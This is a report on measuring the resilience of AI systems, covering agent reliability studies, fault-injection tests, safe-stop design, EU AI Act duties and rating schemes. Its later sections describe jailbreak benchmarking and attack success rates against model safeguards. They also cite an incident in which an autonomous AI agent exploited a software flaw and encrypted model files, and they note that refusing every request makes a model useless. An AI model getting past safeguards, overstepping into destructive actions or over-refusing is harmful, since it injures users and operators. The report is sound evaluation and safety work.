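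The closest evidence is how often models expressed doubt when they were wrong. Anthropic's models did so on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A stated doubt could prompt the user to check the answer. But Kelly and colleagues didn't count the doubts in correct answers, so it is unclear whether the models express doubt more often when they are wrong.

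### Does reliability grow with capability?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and injected tool faults. They also asked the agents how confident they were in their answers.

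The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources. Outcome consistency for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. A task run five times scores 1 if all the runs succeed or all fail, but 0.36 if four succeed. Predictability measures how well an agent's confidence matches its success. Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1.

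Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

Reliability and accuracy still tend to go together. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the scores of all 15 agents, so readers can calculate correlations from them. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

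| Score | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.92 |
| Predictability | 0.93 |
| Consistency | 0.54 |
| Robustness | 0.31 |

The figure for predictability partly results from the formula used to calculate it. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. Agents were often overconfident, especially in customer service, so predictability, which makes up a third of the overall score, partly measures capability.

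The gap between the growth in accuracy and the growth in reliability also depends on the units. The least reliable agent in the table has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69, and the most reliable has 74.6% and 0.87. On a 100-point scale, accuracy differs by 58 points and reliability by 18. The gap is much smaller when measured as the reduction in distance from a perfect score, which is 70% for accuracy and 58% for reliability.

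Robustness, the part closest to resilience, correlates weakly with accuracy. With only 15 agents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.7. Eight agents, including the least accurate one, received the maximum score for handling tool faults, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that most models handle technical failures well.

The test was very mild, however. Faults occurred in 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode the testing software then retries each failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only 10.5% of faults remain after all three retries. If the experiments worked this way, the testing software resolved most faults itself, and the agent saw only about 2% of calls fail.

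Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours. In software engineering, the average score, which gave credit for partly completed work, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some models moved several places in the ranking as tasks got longer. These results are a good reason to distrust benchmarks made up of short tasks, but they are weaker evidence that reliability is separate from capability, because doing long tasks is itself a capability.

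### Model X and model Y

Even with good data, the choice of formula can decide which model looks more resilient. Suppose a disturbance reduces model X's success rate from 95% to 85% and model Y's from 60% to 52%.

| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 10 | 8 |
| Share of normal success kept | 89.5% | 86.7% |
| Failures multiplied by | 3 | 1.2 |

Y loses fewer points, X keeps a larger share of its score, and X's failures triple while Y's rise by a fifth.

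Counting points gives every additional failure equal weight. Over 1,000 tasks, the disturbance causes 100 more failures for X's users and 80 more for Y's, and this number is what matters to whoever has to correct them. But the measure favours weak models because they have fewer successes to lose, and a model that always fails would show no drop at all.

Comparing models by the share of successes they keep relies on the assumption that a disturbance spoils a certain proportion of the tasks that would otherwise have succeeded. If it spoiled one in ten of these for both models, X would fall from 95% to 85.5% and Y from 60% to 54%, and each would keep 90% of its successes. The comparison is fair only if both models' successes are equally exposed to the disturbance, and they may not be. Y probably succeeds mostly on easier tasks, which need fewer tool calls and so are exposed to fewer faults.

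Measuring how many times failures multiply is useful to an office that has planned around the normal failure rate. A receptionist with time to correct 5 bookings in 100 would struggle with 15. However, this measure puts strong models at a disadvantage. A model that goes from 1 failure in 1,000 to 10 has multiplied its failures by 10, while Y's failures could multiply by no more than 2.5 even if it failed every task.

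*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on ten sets of tasks, with and without tool faults. In the runs with faults, each call that wasn't deliberately blocked had up to a 40% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or an out-of-date value. The success rate fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set.

On 114 telecom customer-service tasks, faults reduced GLM-4.7's success rate from 89.5% to 68.4%, tripling its failures. The success rate of Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 21.1% to 19.3%. Qwen lost fewer points and kept a larger share of its score (91% compared with 76%), but only the success rates themselves show that GLM still solved more than three times as many tasks during the faults.

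A tester could also compare X and Y only on tasks that both solve without a disturbance. This removes much of the difference in difficulty, but it introduces a new error. Suppose Y always solves 50 tasks in 100, solves another 20 half the time, and never solves the remaining 30. In one undisturbed run, it solves about 60. If the tester keeps those 60 and runs Y on them again, still without a disturbance, Y will solve only about 55. The tester should use one set of runs to choose the tasks and another to measure the baseline.

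### What would show that a resilience test adds information

If models' scores with and without a disturbance were almost perfectly correlated, a buyer could rank the models by their benchmark scores alone, but would still need a resilience test to find out how much the disturbance lowered those scores.

To be useful, a resilience test must give repeatable results and predict something outside the test. A low correlation with capability scores doesn't prove that it does either, since random numbers would also have a low correlation. To check repeatability, the tester can divide the disturbances into two halves and see whether models that outperform others of equal capability on one half also do so on the other. As an example of prediction, resilience scores and benchmark scores together should predict next year's hours of failed service better than benchmark scores alone.

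Using the same baseline run to measure both capability and loss can create a false correlation. A lucky run raises a model's capability score and makes its later loss look bigger, so capable models would seem less resilient. Using separate baseline runs avoids this too.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) varies repetition, wording and tool faults together, but it covers only two models, too few to calculate a useful correlation. The seven models that Chen and colleagues tested give a rough idea of the correlation. These are their results on 114 retail customer-service tasks.

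| Model | Success without faults | Success with faults | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 64.9% | 56.1% | 86% |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.5% | 29.8% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.9% | 42.1% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.0% | 37.7% | 66% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.1% | 15.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.0% | 21.1% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 17.5% | 42% |

Success rates with and without faults have a correlation of about 0.73, so the scores without faults account for roughly half of the variation in the scores with faults. Four of the models solved between 56% and 61% of the tasks without faults, but between 16% and 42% with faults. The difference between the best and worst of these four with faults is much too large to be due to chance. It also seems to hold across tasks, at least: Qwen3-4B lost more points than any other model on all six sets of tasks in two related retail and airline collections. The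 kinds of fault were the same throughout, so Qwen3-4B might do better with other kinds.

Chen and colleagues also changed a model's resilience directly, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. They gave Qwen3-4B notes on which tools could replace each other, when to retry, and how often tasks had succeeded after each kind of error. On 402 retail tasks, its success rate rose from 20.1% to 36.9% with faults but only from 64.3% to 65.3% without them, so a benchmark run without faults would have shown almost none of the improvement.

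After every task, the software updated the notes according to whether the benchmark had marked the task as a success, which is feedback an office couldn't easily provide. But training the model to recover also raised its success rate with faults to 26.4% when it was tested without the notes, and left its normal success rate at 64.5%.

### When capability causes resilience

Recovering from a fault is itself a task. The agent has to notice that something is wrong, think of another approach and carry it out, so a model that is better at tasks in general should also be better at recovering. If general capability is the main cause of resilience, developers could improve resilience simply by building more capable models.

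Some evidence supports this view. In the retail test, larger Qwen models kept a larger share of their fault-free score, from 28% for the smallest to 73% for the largest. The smallest is also a different version, trained to reason at length, so size may not be the only cause. MiniMax had the highest fault-free score and kept the largest share of it. Consistency also improves in new releases. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on the strict measure in Humanity's First Exam, compared with 49.7% for Fable 5.1.

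In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier version of their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain how they could be wrong about reliability. If agents become accurate enough, unpredictable errors may be rare enough to tolerate. They think this would take an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% for agents that work alone where mistakes have serious consequences, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They also acknowledge that reliability can improve quickly even if it improves more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their early results would reach 100% reliability in three years, although they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

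A model that always succeeds on a capability benchmark is necessarily consistent on it, but may still not be resilient, because its perfect score was measured under good conditions.

Capability also helps less with some faults than with others. Kaynar and colleagues found that the kind of fault explained 1.6 times as much of the variation in false answers as the choice of model did. DeepSeek-V4 gave the fewest false answers overall, but it still gave them in 27.2% of runs where a tool returned only part of the data.

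Much of a system's resilience also comes from outside the model. The scheduling assistant stopped confirming meetings because a check in the surrounding software detected the failed calls. To find out whether a stronger model would make that check unnecessary, the office could run the same outage four times, testing the old model and a new one with the check on and off. If the new model stopped confirming meetings even with the check off, its capability would have replaced the check for that kind of outage.

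## Safety evaluation and legal requirements

A stronger model may recover from more disturbances and still restore a harmful service. For example, an AI system could keep giving dangerous medical advice through every outage, and its performance curve would stay flat. In a resilience assessment, it could therefore rank above a system that shuts down at the first fault, even though it would rank lower in a safety evaluation.

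### When stopping is the right response

Suppose a hospital pump gives a patient a strong painkiller through a vein. Too much of the drug can stop the patient's breathing, so an AI controller uses a breathing sensor to adjust the dose every minute. The sensor comes loose but keeps reporting healthy breathing. If the pump keeps adjusting the dose based on these readings, it may kill the patient. It should instead enter a safe state by stopping and calling a nurse.

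A drug pump that safely stops when its sensor has a fault looks worse on a performance curve than one that ignores the fault. If a nurse takes 20 minutes to refit the sensor, the safe pump delivers the drug for 40 minutes of that hour and retains 67% of its normal performance, while the other pump retains 100%.

With another drug, stopping the pump could kill the patient. Some patients in intensive care need a constant supply of a drug that keeps up their blood pressure, and its effect wears off within minutes. If the blood-pressure sensor fails, the pump should keep giving the last dose it set from good readings and alert a nurse.

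| Response to a false reading | Painkiller | Blood-pressure drug |
|---|---|---|
| Keep adjusting the dose | Possible overdose | Dose may be far too high or too low |
| Hold the last good dose | Risky if breathing gets worse | Safest until a nurse arrives |
| Stop | Safest, but the pain returns | Possibly fatal |

The second patient's safety depends on the pump continuing to run, so making it safer for that patient also makes it more resilient. A self-driving car is in between. It should stop after a serious fault, but not in the fast lane of a motorway, so it needs to keep working well enough to reach the side of the road.

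### What a written requirement settles

The hospital can remove much of the conflict by writing down what the pump must do during a fault. For the painkiller, the pump might have to stop within a minute, sound an alarm, and start again within five minutes of the nurse refitting the sensor. Under this requirement, the pump that stops passes and the one that ignores the fault fails.

The tester should time the stop and the restart separately. A quick stop is nearly always good for this patient, but a pump that restarts as soon as the readings look normal could be reacting to another false reading. Asking a nurse to confirm the restart makes recovery slower but safer.

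The requirement doesn't help the pump distinguish a loose sensor from a patient who has rolled over. Suppose that in one year the sensors on a ward come loose 20 times and produce another 1,000 unusual readings for harmless reasons. On a cautious setting, the pumps stop all 1,020 times. On a tolerant setting, they stop for 19 of the loose sensors and 50 of the harmless readings. The cautious setting prevents one more dangerous event but causes 950 more needless interruptions, and somebody has to weigh one harm against the other. For the painkiller, the extra interruptions are probably worthwhile, unless the alarms become so frequent that nurses start to ignore them.

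Fast recovery makes the safer setting more practical for a hospital, because each needless interruption leaves the patient without pain relief for less time. If each interruption lasts 20 minutes, the 950 interruptions add up to about 317 hours. If a nurse can check the patient and restart the pump in two minutes, the total is about 32 hours.

### Functional safety and AI

Engineers who build machinery, cars and medical devices already have methods for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) discusses how to apply these methods to AI.

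In this report, harm means physical injury or damage to human health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk, so engineers have to decide how much risk to tolerate before they can call anything safe.

ISO/IEC covers three uses of AI, which the painkiller pump can illustrate:

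- AI can be part of a safety function. For example, a model might recognise the loose sensor and stop the pump.
- A safety function without AI can guard equipment that AI controls. A simple circuit might cap the dose regardless of what the controller requests.
- AI can help engineers design a safety function, for instance by analysing past overdoses to suggest where the cap should be.

The fixed cap is the easiest to defend, because engineers can test it thoroughly without understanding the model. But it is the same for every patient, so a cap low enough to protect a frail patient may leave a heavier one in pain. Among other measures, ISO/IEC suggests detecting trouble and switching to another component, supervising the AI to keep it within safe limits, and combining components that differ from one another.

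Resilience evidence enters a safety argument when engineers estimate how often a fault leads to harm. Suppose a pump's sensor comes loose once in every 2,000 hours of use, and the patient is in danger if the pump runs for more than a minute afterwards. A tester loosens the sensor 300 times, and the pump stops within a minute every time. The tester can be 95% confident that it would fail to stop in fewer than about 1% of such cases, which limits the rate of dangerous events to:

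 1/2,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 200,000 hours

Running day and night, 500 pumps operate for a total of 4.38 million hours a year, so the limit allows about 22 dangerous events a year. To lower the limit to one event a year, the tester would need about 6,600 trials without a failure. A second protection, such as the cap, would be more practical. If it also failed in fewer than 1% of cases, and independently of the first, the limit would be about one dangerous event in five years.

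This argument uses only the time the pump takes to reach its safe state. The time it takes to resume normal service affects the patient's comfort but not the overdose risk. For the blood-pressure drug, an interruption is itself a hazardous event, so the engineers would also need the recovery time.

Fast recovery can also hide what ISO/IEC calls a systematic failure, which has a definite cause and can be eliminated only by changing the product's design, its manufacturing or how people use it. If the model always misreads small children's breathing, restarting the pump restores normal service in seconds, but the failure recurs with the next small child. A tester can detect this by repeating the disturbance after each recovery.

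ISO/IEC also warns that if a model keeps changing, its behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. Adaptation that improves a resilience score could therefore invalidate the safety argument, at least until engineers repeat the tests.

TR 5469 only provides information and sets no requirements, so companies cannot conform to it. SC 42 is working on TS 22440, a series of technical specifications with the same title. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed the series as under development in July 2026.

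### The "resilience gap" in misuse tests

Tests of chatbots and language models use a broader idea of harm, which includes hate speech and defamation, and a narrower idea of resilience. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, measures how well models keep to their safety rules when users try to get around them, which is called jailbreaking.

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe the method. The tester first sends a system 1,200 prompts on 12 kinds of harmful subject and counts the share of safe responses. The tester then turns the same prompts into attacks, sends them again, and subtracts:

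 resilience gap = safe share without attacks − safe share under attack

Across 39 text systems, the safe share fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, so the share of unsafe responses roughly doubled. Thirty-five systems got a lower grade under attack, and none got a grade above "Good". Five systems that also accept images did slightly worse, falling from 83.3% to 58.0%. These are some of the results for text systems:

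| Kind of harm | Safe without attacks | Safe under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 88.9% | 63.2% | 25.7 points |
| Violent crimes | 75.2% | 55.9% | 19.3 points |
| Sexual content | 59.3% | 52.9% | 6.4 points |
| All 12 kinds | 79.9% | 60.1% | 19.8 points |

Sexual content has the smallest gap of the 12 kinds, but it also has the lowest share of safe responses both with and without attacks, so that share had less room to fall.

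The labels are a bigger problem. They come from a language model that judges every response. Goel and colleagues tested this judge on 921 items with known labels, which they had altered with the same kinds of attack. It accepted 17.1% of the unsafe responses as safe and rejected 29.7% of the safe ones. These error rates suggest that about 81% of the responses under attack were really safe. The judge must reject fewer safe responses when there is no attack, because a 29.7% rejection rate would limit scores to about 70%, and the average without attacks was 79.9%. Part of the measured gap between scores with and without attacks may therefore come from the judge and not from the systems. Nobody can calculate the true gap without the judge's error rates on ordinary responses.

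Goel and colleagues consider the judge too inaccurate for a finished benchmark, but stable enough to grade systems in a draft one. They also warn that the gap does not measure risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Every kind of attack has equal weight in the score, so adding weak ones makes all the systems look better.

These results, from October 2025, are still the latest of their kind. MLCommons planned to follow the draft with a full version in early 2026. In February it published a way of classifying attacks, which MLCommons (2026) describes as "not a Benchmark release", and a page archived in June still listed the draft as the current version. The draft covers only English prompts and openly available models, which MLCommons does not name.

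Newer tests name specific hazards, but they measure something different from resilience. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For help with chemical weapons, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 against GPT-6.2 Astra would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The tracker doesn't subtract a baseline, which suits this kind of risk because an attacker cares about the chance of success, not how much it has changed.

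A model that refuses every request has a resilience gap of zero and a perfect safety record, but it is useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also scores how often a model answers harmless requests on similar subjects, though it gives refusals more weight. Resilience assessments could use the same idea, since the required capability during an attack should usually include serving everyone who isn't attacking.

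### Why the gap leaves out recovery

Each prompt in the MLCommons test starts a new conversation with an unchanged model, so an attack has no lasting effects to recover from. The resilience gap therefore measures what the standards call robustness. RAND uses "resilience" in both senses on a single page about misuse. Its general description of resilience testing includes recovering from failures, while its method for language models only checks whether output stays within the intended limits.

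A tester could measure recovery from misuse at two levels. Within a conversation, the tester could check whether a model that has given one harmful answer refuses the next harmful request. For the whole service, the tester could record how long the company takes to notice and block a successful attack, and whether the fix also stops similar attacks without blocking harmless questions. A company that fixes a large gap in its safeguards within two hours might do less harm than one that takes a month to fix a smaller gap.

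Goel and colleagues come close to this by placing the benchmark in a management cycle, in which a company measures the gap, makes repairs and tests again. Comparing the two tests would show how much of the loss the repairs had reversed. The grades depend only on the share of unsafe responses, so a company gets no credit for a quick repair.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) makes resilience a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, which must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. These include systems that screen job applicants and many that perform safety functions in medical devices or essential services. The scheduling assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

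Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within them or in their surroundings, especially where they interact with people or other systems. Suppliers have to take technical and organisational measures. They may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The painkiller pump could meet this requirement, because a safe stop can be part of compliance.

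The requirement to be "as resilient as possible" is demanding but hard to test against. It has no unit of measurement and no upper limit, since a supplier can nearly always add another backup. The rest of the law tempers this by requiring an appropriate level of robustness, but two assessors could still disagree about what is appropriate.

High-risk systems must also resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, suppliers need measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control AI-specific attacks. Responding to attacks and resolving them go beyond robustness, so a resilience gap would be incomplete evidence without records or drills that show how the supplier deals with a successful attack.

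Article 15 also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Suppliers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose a recruitment tool recommends 60 applicants from one college for every 40 from another, although the two groups are equally good. The employer hires in that proportion, and the tool learns from the people hired. If each round of training multiplies the ratio between the groups by 1.5, the split becomes 69 to 31 after one round and 77 to 23 after two.

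A performance curve might show no dip here, because the tool's recommendations would increasingly match the employer's past decisions. Testers can detect the loop by running each version on the same set of applicants, whose quality somebody has judged independently. The harm also begins without an outage or attack, so an assessment that starts only when the tester injects a fault would miss it.

### When the rules apply

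These duties do not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, has postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the recruitment tool, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems embedded in products, which would probably include the hospital pump.

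SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the AI Act no longer applies directly to products under the EU's Machinery Regulation. The European Commission can instead add AI safety requirements to that regulation. It can also limit how far the AI Act applies where other product laws already contain similar requirements. A factory robot and a recruitment tool could therefore face different resilience requirements.

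PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the postponement was meant to give European standards bodies time to finish the harmonised standards. These standards, which the bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into requirements a company can follow. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that once a standard is published, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system built to the standard meets the law.

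The presumption of conformity holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", as the European Commission notes in its draft request for the standards. If the robustness standard measured only how far performance falls, a supplier that followed it would still need other evidence of recovery wherever the law requires it.

### The state of the European standards

The standard most relevant to resilience is one of the least advanced. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible, originally planned a single document covering both accuracy and robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German register of projects, gives that document's start date as 15 May 2025. CEN and CENELEC have since split the document in two, and the DIN entries for robustness and accuracy both give a start date of 4 August 2026.

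| Subject | Document | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Separate project begun August 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Separate project begun August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft sent to members in May 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in 2026 |

The cybersecurity draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is further along, so suppliers may get detailed rules on resisting attacks well before any on handling accidental faults. That order would be odd, because a recruitment tool or a pump is likely to encounter faults such as loose connections more often than attacks.

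The robustness project has just under 16 months between its start and the date the first duties apply. In that time, experts must write a draft, national members must comment on it, and the Commission must review the published text. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed to skip the final vote on delayed AI standards if members approve the draft at the comment stage. This saves time but postpones members' comments to the next version, so the first robustness standard could be published with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

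Smith's *What happened* attributes the delays partly to the number of people who have to agree, and partly to the Commission asking for standards in areas with no established practice. The second reason seems to fit resilience well, because researchers still disagree about which measures to use and have few results from real products on which to base a limit.

Suppliers can meet the Act without a harmonised standard, but they have to justify their own method. The power-grid test by Tjhay and colleagues, which responds to the Act's requirements, is one model. A supplier could inject faults that are likely in the intended use, report the loss of performance and the recovery, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

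### AI in critical infrastructure

In electricity and water supply, a loss of service is often the harm to prevent. Pendleton and colleagues contrast a failed AI model at a bank, which might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, with a failed control system at a utility, which might leave homes without power or water. They want US governments and companies to build resilience into AI for critical infrastructure now, while changes are still affordable. As a warning, they point to utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

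The preface to their December 2026 paper states that AI is expected to replace some human labour, which leaves fewer people able to step in when it fails. Operators that rely on manual control as a backup should therefore check that enough staff can still do it, perhaps by having them run the plant without AI for a shift each month. If the same people take longer to do the same work every year, the backup is getting weaker, even though the AI may be working perfectly.

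AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI helps to manage the power grid, but it runs in data centres that need electricity and communications. After a large blackout, the software that operators normally use to restore power might be unavailable because the power is off. A test that disables only the AI, while power and communications still work, would make recovery look easier than it is.

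Guidance for operators already mentions safe stops. Utility Dive reports that US and allied agencies have published four principles for using AI in industrial control systems, one of which concerns fail-safes. A NIST concept note includes both fail-safe controllers for robots and vehicles and AI that keeps data centres running during emergencies. Operators need to decide whether each part of a plant should stop safely or keep running. A water company, for example, might shut down an AI system that doses chlorine but keep the pumps running under manual control.

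To make such plans measurable, the operator also has to specify how much service must continue. PCAST, a council that advises the US president on science and technology, has recommended performance goals that define "minimum viable delivery objectives" for essential services. For the water company, an objective might be to supply 95% of homes with at least 50 litres of safe water per person per day, starting within 24 hours of the AI failing. The company could test the switch to manual control in one district and estimate the rest by simulation. It would have to measure water quality as well as quantity, because contaminated water would count towards a target based on litres alone.

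## Turning measurements into a rating or a pass mark

A water company that tests its switch to manual control can compare one result with one objective. But most assessments cover several disturbances, and someone has to decide from all the results whether to approve the system. The same results can produce a respectable score or a failure, depending on how the assessor combines them.

### Four ways to combine the same results

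Suppose a tester disturbs two scheduling assistants, E and F, in three ways: a slow calendar tool, a server restart, and a model update that swaps the day and month. Over an eight-hour working day, E retains 95%, 90% and 40% of its normal performance in the three tests, and F retains 70% in each.

| Method | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 75% | 70% |
| Worst case | 40% | 70% |
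| Floor of 60% for every disturbance | Fail | Pass |
| Profile | 95%, 90%, 40% | 70%, 70%, 70% |

E wins on the average but loses on the worst case and the floor. A score of 75% does not show that E loses more than half its normal performance after the update. Its supplier could raise the average to 80% without fixing that problem, either by raising the other two results to 100% or by adding a fourth disturbance on which E retains 95%. A harmonic mean, which gives low results more weight, would put E at 64% and rank F first, but E would still meet a pass mark of 60%.

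The worst-case score exposes E's weakness, but it depends heavily on the list of disturbances, because a severe enough disturbance will reduce every system's score to zero. Measurement error alone also lowers the worst-case score as the tester adds disturbances. If a system truly retains 80% after every disturbance and each measurement is typically off by five points, the lowest of three results will average about 76% and the lowest of 20 about 71%. Repeating the worst test with fresh runs gives a fairer figure.

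A floor produces a clear pass or fail, and good results elsewhere can't make up for a bad one, but the result is less reliable for systems near the boundary. A system that truly retains 62%, measured with a typical error of two points, will fail a 60% floor about one time in six. If the tester requires 95% confidence that the true figure is above the floor, the same system will fail about three times in four, and its supplier will have to pay for more runs to show that it passes.

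A system can also stop completely and still meet a floor on the share retained. E's 95% could mean that it worked slightly less well all day or did nothing for 24 minutes. If performance must never fall below some level, the tester has to apply the floor to every moment of the performance curve.

The profile keeps all this information but leaves the decision to the reader, which is reasonable when there are three disturbances but a lot to ask when there are thirty. A standard could sensibly combine the methods by setting floors that rule out outcomes nobody should accept and publishing the profile alongside the pass or fail result. An average could then help buyers choose among the systems that pass, as long as they can see the weights.

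### Who sets the weights and floors

The organisation that runs the assessment scheme normally makes these choices. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), an early outline of a standard, calls this organisation the scheme owner. It could be a government, a trade association, a purchasing agency or a consumer group. The owner decides which properties to assess and what a system must achieve. Suppliers may want a lower minimum than their customers do, so the owner should publish the reasons for its choice.

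Weighting each disturbance by how often it happens can hide E's problem even more than equal weights do. Suppose that in a year the calendar tool is slow on 40 days, the server restarts on 8, and an update swaps the dates on 2. E's weighted average is then 92%, although those two days account for 30% of the bookings it loses to disturbances. If a wrong date costs the office ten times as much as any other lost booking, the two days account for 81% of the cost of those losses. The office could estimate that cost, which a laboratory testing assistants for everyone could not do.

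The floor also depends on the use. An office can manage without an assistant for 24 minutes, but the patient on the blood-pressure drug might not survive that long without the pump. A single pass mark of 80% would exclude cheap assistants that suit many offices and allow pumps that no hospital should use. Raising the mark to a level that is safe for pumps would make office software needlessly expensive.

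Other industries have faced this problem too. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) draws on a UK government team's conversations with experts in fields such as nuclear safety and medical devices. Its first takeaway is that context is key. It reports that performance-based requirements in aviation state what to achieve but not how. For the pump, such a requirement might limit any interruption to 30 seconds and let the manufacturer choose between a spare sensor and holding the last good dose.

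Different sectors can still share a measurement method. If the office and the hospital used the same definitions of loss and recovery time, a laboratory could test both products the same way and compare each with its own sector's minimum. ISO/IEC's outline allows for this, since it lets scheme owners set different levels of assessment according to the risk.

### What existing schemes rate

A rating can describe how a system behaved under a disturbance, but most current schemes rate whether an organisation has procedures that should help with one.

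RAID-AI is a free online tool for organisations that want to protect their AI systems from ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files until the victim pays. Poireault (2026) reports in *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus* that users rate their own controls from zero to five. Some controls are general, such as recovery and protecting sensitive data, and others are specific to AI. The tool doesn't connect to the organisation's systems or verify the answers. This makes it safe and easy to use, and a team using it may well discover a missing backup. But a company could honestly give its recovery plan a high rating without ever timing a restoration.

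The OECD incident monitor entry *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models* (2026) describes the kind of event RAID-AI is meant for. In July 2026 an AI agent exploited a flaw in Langflow, a framework for building AI applications, and encrypted model files and training data. A victim of such an attack needs to know how soon the model will work again and whether the restored copy behaves as it did before. A tester could measure both by deleting a copy of the model and having staff restore it from backups.

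SANS Institute's *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026), which has 15 questions on AI security, partly guards against optimistic answers. Users who can't point to a document, policy or metric are supposed to cap their answer at the second of five stages. A document only shows that a plan exists, so a stricter version could also apply the cap to untested recovery plans.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has published two rating models. *AI Resilience* (2024) proposes a benchmarking model for AI quality, inspired by evolution, that includes diversity as a way to make AI safer. This is closer to rating a system's behaviour, but it is a concept within a wider governance guide, and a laboratory would presumably have to choose its own disturbances and minimum acceptable results to apply it. Diversity is also hard to include in one system's score because it is a property of a group.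 The *AI Security Maturity Model* rates an organisation's security programme in twelve categories with five levels, so it checks procedures rather than behaviour.

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), a government technical body, may come closest to rating resilience. It proposed voluntary standards for assessing and rating the robustness of AI in telecom networks and digital infrastructure, and invited comments until 15 December 2024, according to *MeitY and DoT working on projects for fair AI development*. *Standardised set of norms for AI systems*, an IOD Global blog post about press coverage of the plan, reports that one parameter would be how long a company takes to restore its system after hacking, malware or a breakdown.

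Restoration time measures behaviour and goes beyond what most standards call robustness. Its value would depend on who does the timing, since a company that times itself could leave out the days before anyone noticed a silent failure. TEC has some experience with this type of standard, as it already has one for assessing fairness. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, 2025) proposes extending it.

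Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture* describes another telecoms scheme, a planned certification based on a benchmark of companies' governance and trust procedures.

The advantage of checking procedures is that it can cover events too expensive or dangerous to cause. For example, an auditor can check that a utility has fuel for its generators and staff who know how to start them, without blacking out a city to see whether the utility's AI recovers.

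### Conformity assessment and the ISO/IEC 25336 project

ISO/IEC defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A supplier's statement that its own product meets the requirements is a declaration, while the same statement from an independent body is certification. Accreditation is a check that the certifying body or laboratory is competent and impartial. A conformity assessment scheme sets out what to assess, which requirements apply and how to carry out the assessment.

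The 2024 outline belongs to a project, originally numbered ISO/IEC 25336, to guide people who design such schemes for AI. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), the committee agreed in October 2024 to develop it jointly with ISO's committee on conformity assessment and renumber it 42007. The German register lists an August 2026 edition of the draft, ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2026), which is open for public comment until 3 November.

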